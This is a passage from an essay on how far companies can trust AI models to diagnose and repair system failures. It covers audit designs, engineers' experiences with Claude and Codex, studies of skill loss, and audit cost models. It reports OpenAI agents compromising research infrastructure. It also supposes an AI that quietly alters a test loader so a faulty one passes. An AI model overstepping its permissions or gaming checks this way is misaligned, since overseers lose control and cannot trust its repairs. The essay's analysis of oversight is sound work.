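The human result is encouraging, but people were still wrong in more than 40% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding judges helped people in one version, where a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. None of the group methods significantly helped the AI judges. In groups of similar judges, those in the minority abandoned a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one.

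Nobody in that experiment could run a test to settle the argument, but engineers diagnosing a failure usually can. Debates about diagnoses should therefore be more useful than those in the experiment, provided that the models have to name an observation that their explanations predict differently.

### A person decides

The remaining reply is that a person can make the decision, but people are not exempt from premise 2, as the errors in the experts' physics solutions show. The person judging a diagnosis is also usually in a weak position. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone who questions a single model about its answer is in the one-sided setup that researchers compare with debate. In earlier experiments of that kind, many human errors arose because the model had obscured the relevant evidence.

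That paper's guarantees depend on both how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person performs the check incorrectly. If a check passes 5% of false claims when someone performs it properly, and people perform it incorrectly 10% of the time, up to 15% of false claims can get through. In that case, making the procedure clearer may help more than making the test stricter.

A person can more reasonably reject premise 1, at least if trust means certainty, and act on a diagnosis that may be wrong. They then have to decide whether another check is worth its cost. In the earlier example, a second checker with unrelated mistakes reduced the share of wrong diagnoses from 2.7% to 0.3%. If acting on a wrong diagnosis costs $20,000, that check saves about $480 on average, before counting the right diagnoses it rejects. If the checkers share half of their misses, it saves about $240. If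 acting on a wrong diagnosis costs $2 million instead, the savings are about $48,000 with unrelated mistakes and $24,000 with half of the misses shared.

A mistaken repair does less harm if people can undo it. The bird company can keep last week's model ready and switch back within minutes if the new one does badly with users, so it can act after one or two good experiments. A company whose repair permanently deletes customers' data should check for longer, or find a repair that it can reverse.

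## Deciding what people must still do

A company can leave more of the diagnosis to AI if it can undo a repair within minutes. What its people need to know depends on which parts of the work they still do.

### Four ways to divide the work

People can diagnose the failure themselves and use AI as a tool. At the bird company, an engineer asks an AI model to list the week's code changes and plot the accuracy, but the engineer decides what to suspect. This requires a mental model of the system, as Rasmussen's third level does. If the engineer gets stuck, everyone knows the failure is still unexplained. A problem is harder to notice if the AI model leaves the loader change off its list and the engineer reasons well from incomplete evidence.

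AI can instead propose causes for people to test. The person has to know what the system is for and how to design an experiment whose result would differ if the proposed cause were wrong, but does not need to have read the loader. Most wrong proposals fail the test, as the proposal of overfitting does when the engineer runs the training pictures through the test loader. A wrong proposal passes when it predicts the same result as the true cause and nobody has thought of the true cause.

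In a third arrangement, the company acts on the AI's diagnoses and people audit a sample of them. The auditors must be able to diagnose the sampled failures from scratch. Otherwise, they can only judge whether the explanations sound plausible. Outside the sample, people discover a wrong diagnosis only if the failure returns or causes new trouble. Audits also reveal patterns slowly. If the AI makes a particular mistake once a month and people audit one diagnosis in ten, it takes ten months on average for an auditor to see the mistake.

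Finally, the AI can diagnose and repair the system alone and report afterwards. People don't have to understand any particular failure, but they must specify beforehand what the system should do, what the AI may change and how to reverse its changes. If the AI changed the bird app's test loader to match the faulty loader, people would first learn of the problem when a user complained that the app had misidentified a robin.

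### How companies divide it now

Several engineers have described how they use models when a live system fails. One is Palcuie, who works at Anthropic on keeping Claude available to users. In his March 2026 talk, *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, he answers no, and points out that his team would have less need to hire if a model could take over its on-call shifts. But he also says that since January he has turned to Claude before opening his monitoring dashboards.

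Palcuie's best example is from New Year's Eve, when Anthropic's servers began returning errors. Claude traced them to image-handling code that had been live for weeks, then investigated why it was failing only now. Each failing request it opened contained exactly 22 images. About 200 accounts were sending such requests, and they belonged to a batch of roughly 4,000 that somebody had created from one email template. Most of the others had never sent a request. Claude concluded this was fraud. Palcuie said he would have filed the errors as an ordinary bug and not called the team that handles account abuse.

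His worst example involves a cache that saves intermediate results, so that the servers don't have to reprocess a whole prompt for every new word. When they lose this cache, they have to process many prompts again, and the number of requests on Palcuie's graphs roughly doubles just as errors appear. Claude repeatedly read this as a surge in demand and advised adding servers. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. He said that a note in Claude's standing instructions fixes this case, but that Claude still confuses correlation with causation in others.

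The same tool can help or mislead a newcomer. One of Palcuie's colleagues, two or three months into the job and not yet trained for on-call work, used Claude on some logs and found the line that was crashing before Palcuie had read two pages of them. But Palcuie also warned that a new colleague would immediately accept demand as the explanation, whereas he had seen the lost cache too often to ignore it.

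The software company Atlassian also still relies heavily on human expertise to find a cause among hundreds of connected services, according to its account published by CNCF (2026), a foundation for open-source cloud software. Its engineers compare metrics, logs and traces by eye.

Another Anthropic team has gone further in letting AI propose causes. *Claude on call*, by the engineer Sachin Malhotra, describes how Claude responds first when the company's system for automatically building and testing code fails. One evening, about 44 tests on a new service were not running. Claude found that they had disappeared when somebody turned on a feature that morning, and judged that it was safe to turn off. A colleague did so, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that errors had returned to normal. Malhotra used to spend about an hour on such a problem. Claude now posts its first analysis a median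 of 14 minutes after an incident opens.

Malhotra concedes that Claude isn't always right the first time but gives no error rate, so the 14-minute figure measures only speed. Engineers can add hypotheses while Claude works, and they review its code fixes before merging them. In one narrow area, his team goes as far as the fourth arrangement, with a separate agent that releases new features to a small share of traffic, watches for problems, and raises or lowers that share automatically. This task suits automation because each step is small and easy to reverse.

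The two Anthropic engineers differ on how much to trust written records of past failures. On Malhotra's team, Claude adds the root cause and fix of each resolved incident to a log by itself, and reads the log at the start of every investigation. Palcuie found Claude's incident reports readable but too quick to settle on a single cause. His team has Claude mark uncertain points, and the report stays unofficial until a person has resolved them all. Palcuie's caution seems justified, since a false root cause in the log would give every later investigation the same wrong starting point.

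#### OpenAI's support sessions

OpenAI wrote in its September 2026 report that attendance had declined at several teams' office hours, where researchers could bring experiments that weren't working. One team had stopped holding office hours so it could spend the time on other improvements. Posts in one of the main internal support channels also fell, and as far as the company knows, the questions did not move to another channel staffed by people.

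The report does not describe any audit of the fixes that agents now supply in place of office hours. Office hours probably worked as an informal audit, because the support team saw which faults kept coming back. A team that stops holding them needs another way to identify recurring faults.

People still had to step in during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so somebody had to notice when an agent needed help. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 standard workdays for every day of human work. At that ratio, people can no longer follow everything the agents do, so they have to choose which parts to check.

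The same report contains a warning about letting agents repair systems alone. On July 20, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored the service with tighter restrictions. An agent that repairs a system needs permission to change it, and a company has to limit that permission before it knows what changes the next failure will require.

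#### A model that helped debug its own training

OpenAI had already used early versions of GPT‑5.3‑Codex to debug that model's training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results, according to *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (February 2026). Engineers also used Codex to find out why the system was reusing less of its saved computation than expected, and it built tools that helped researchers see how the new model's behaviour differed from that of earlier ones.

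This product announcement includes no count of wrong diagnoses and no information about who confirmed the correct ones, so the work could fit any of the first three arrangements. The tools for researchers fit the first, because people used them to build their own understanding.

Using an early version of the model to diagnose a fault carries an additional risk, because the same development process produced both. If the fault makes the model worse at debugging, it also makes the model worse at finding that fault. A finished older model would be useful for a second diagnosis, even if it is weaker overall.

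### What delegation does to the people who judge

Palcuie said he had not resolved what he called the learning problem. He asked what an engineer learns when Claude finds the fault and suggests returning to the previous version, the engineer approves, and it works. Experienced responders are good at the job because they have been through many failures. Newcomers who never handle the easy failures may be unprepared when a model fails on a hard one.

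#### An experiment with a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested part of this worry in a randomised experiment, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. Half could use a chat assistant, based on the older model GPT-4o, that could supply complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

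The AI group scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27, a statistically significant difference of about 15 percentage points. (The paper reports 17%, and Anthropic's summary gives averages of 50% and 67%.) The AI group also finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The gap was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on those about reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result. Their explanation is plausible, though. The programmers without AI got more practice at debugging because they ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone.

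How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Four participants repeatedly asked it to find or check their mistakes, the closest anyone came to delegating diagnosis. They averaged 24% on the quiz and were also the slowest group, at 31 minutes. Seven who asked only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors averaged 65%. Two who had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86%. These groups are tiny. Their members also chose how to work, so weaker programmers may have asked for more help.

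Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half reported at least seven years of coding experience. Those without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience. The experiment measured what people learned about an unfamiliar tool within an hour, not whether experts lose skills they already have, which would take years to find out.

#### Assisted work hides the loss

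A manager may not notice the effect from everyday results. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, and their earlier scores with AI overstated how well they would do alone. People asked more often when the researchers made asking cheaper. But the researchers did not assign people to ask or not, so some of the difference may come from which people chose to ask.

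Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, found a similar pattern in the records of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming contests. Yao inferred AI use from signs such as fewer quick retries after an error. Two programmers can produce the same work with AI even if one learned from it and the other skipped the practice, and the difference appears to show up in tests that forbid AI. An engineer's record of approving good diagnoses while using AI is therefore poor evidence of whether that engineer could spot a bad one.

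In the interviews reported in *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), most junior developers said that learning through AI tends to be shallower than learning by reading and trial and error. In 12 of 13 accounts, they no longer asked senior colleagues how to implement something. They asked instead whether a piece of work was good enough, relying on the judgment of colleagues who had mostly learned to judge such work before AI could do it.

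### Bainbridge's ironies, and a reply

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in factories and power plants. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator therefore gets the hardest cases, when something has already gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual. But automation has also taken away the routine work in which operators learned that skill.

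Bainbridge gave two reasons why training courses alone cannot replace this work. People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they develop knowledge of how a process behaves only by applying that knowledge and seeing the results. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. She also found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence in situations the instructions don't cover.

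Some of Bainbridge's argument in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) does not apply to debugging. The operators she described sometimes had to stabilise a plant within minutes, and some of the skill they lost was physical. An engineer can often restore last week's version and take days to diagnose the failure. But her argument about knowledge is stronger now than it was in 1983, because those operators had at least run the plant by hand, whereas many engineers will never have written the system they supervise.

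One reply is that judging a diagnosis takes different knowledge from making one, and perhaps less, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. On this view, a company can let its engineers' knowledge of the code fade, as long as they know what the system is for and can tell a good experiment from a bad one.

Bainbridge thought people who only monitor were in an even worse position. They need to know what correct behaviour looks like, which takes training of its own. Even a highly motivated person can pay attention for only about half an hour to a source on which little happens. And if a company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the monitor has what Bainbridge called "an impossible task", because it is unclear on what grounds a human should overrule the computer.

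Experiments partly resolve that last objection, because a person judging a diagnosis can compare it with a test result, which doesn't depend on who reasons better. Her human monitor had to compare the computer's decision with their own opinion in real time.

But somebody has to think of the right test, and Palcuie's lost cache shows that this can require knowing the system. A judge with no experience of it sees requests and errors rise together, hears that demand has grown, and has no reason to object. A habit of asking what else could produce the same graph would help. The judge might then check whether users had really sent more prompts or the servers were reprocessing old ones. To think of that check, though, the judge has to know that the servers keep a cache and what happens when they lose it. Similarly, Regehr recognised Codex's one bad piece of work only because he knew which programs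 the C standard leaves undefined.

Someone judging an AI system's diagnosis doesn't need to know the code line by line, but does need to know what else could have caused the failure and have some idea what each cause would look like. People mostly learn this by diagnosing failures themselves, so a company whose staff stop doing so will eventually run short of people who can judge diagnoses, as well as people who can make them.

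#### Keeping people in practice

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. For software, a company can replay old failures using the evidence available at the time. As she pointed out, nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so the exercises should teach general strategies rather than the answers to particular cases.

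A habit that takes less effort is to have engineers write down their own hypothesis, and what would disprove it, before they read the AI's. This also protects the first and second arrangements against a persuasive wrong answer.

Auditors who see one sound diagnosis after another will stop reading closely. Mixing in a few diagnoses known to be wrong would keep them alert. Bainbridge advised against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Losing trust matters less in an audit, where some distrust is useful. But the company should tell auditors about the practice and reveal each planted case afterwards.

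### What an audit costs

Whether to audit a sample or have people diagnose everything is partly a question of money. Suppose that a human diagnosis costs h and is wrong in a share p of cases. The AI is wrong in a share q, and acting on a wrong diagnosis loses L. People audit a share s of the failures by diagnosing them from scratch without seeing the AI's answer, and the company then acts on the human answer. The expected costs per failure are:

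full human diagnosis = h + p·L

sampled audit = s·(h + p·L) + (1 − s)·q·L

The table assumes that people are wrong 10% of the time and the AI 20%, and that people audit one failure in ten. It values an engineer's time at $150 an hour and excludes the cost of running the AI. A cheap failure takes an hour to diagnose, and a costly one takes 40 hours.

| | Frequent, cheap failures | Rare, costly failures |
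|---|---|---|
| Failures a year | 1,000 | 4 |
| Cost of one human diagnosis | $150 | $6,000 |
| Loss from one wrong diagnosis | $300 | $500,000 |
| Full human diagnosis, per year | $180,000 | $224,000 |
| Sampled audit, per year | $72,000 | $382,400 |

The audit is much cheaper for the frequent failures and much dearer for the rare ones. Subtracting one formula from the other shows why:

saving from the sampled audit = (1 − s)·(h − (q − p)·L)

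The audit saves money if a human diagnosis costs more than the AI's additional mistakes, (q − p)·L. The share audited changes the size of the saving but not which option is cheaper.

Full human diagnosis of the cheap failures would be worth its cost only if the AI were wrong more than 60% of the time, so a rough estimate of its error rate is enough. For the costly failures, the audit is cheaper only if the AI is wrong less than 11.2% of the time, compared with 10% for people. No company can measure a difference that small from four failures a year. Auditing one in ten of them would produce about two audits in five years.

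Testing a diagnosis affects the cost of a failure more than who makes the diagnosis. Suppose that an experiment costs $3,000, exposes nine in ten wrong diagnoses and never rejects a right one. Suppose also that after each rejection, people make a new diagnosis with their usual chance of being right. A costly failure then costs about $15,400 if people make the first diagnosis and $15,800 if the AI does, compared with $56,000 for human diagnosis without the test. For failures like these, the second arrangement, in which AI proposes a diagnosis and people test it, costs about as much as having people do both, provided that people can still take over when the test rejects the AI's diagnosis.

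The formula can also make delegation look right just because the company's engineers have got worse. If years of delegation raise people's error rate to the AI's 20%, the sampled audit becomes the cheaper choice even for the costly failures, at $402,400 a year against $424,000, though both figures are higher than before.

Audits can slow that decline if they are frequent enough. Auditing the cheap failures means 100 diagnoses a year, or 20 from scratch for each of five engineers. The costly failures provide almost no practice, and a week spent on broken tests may not prepare anyone for them, so the company has to pay for exercises on old failures. That spending is hardest to justify when the AI has been doing well. Bainbridge also suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.
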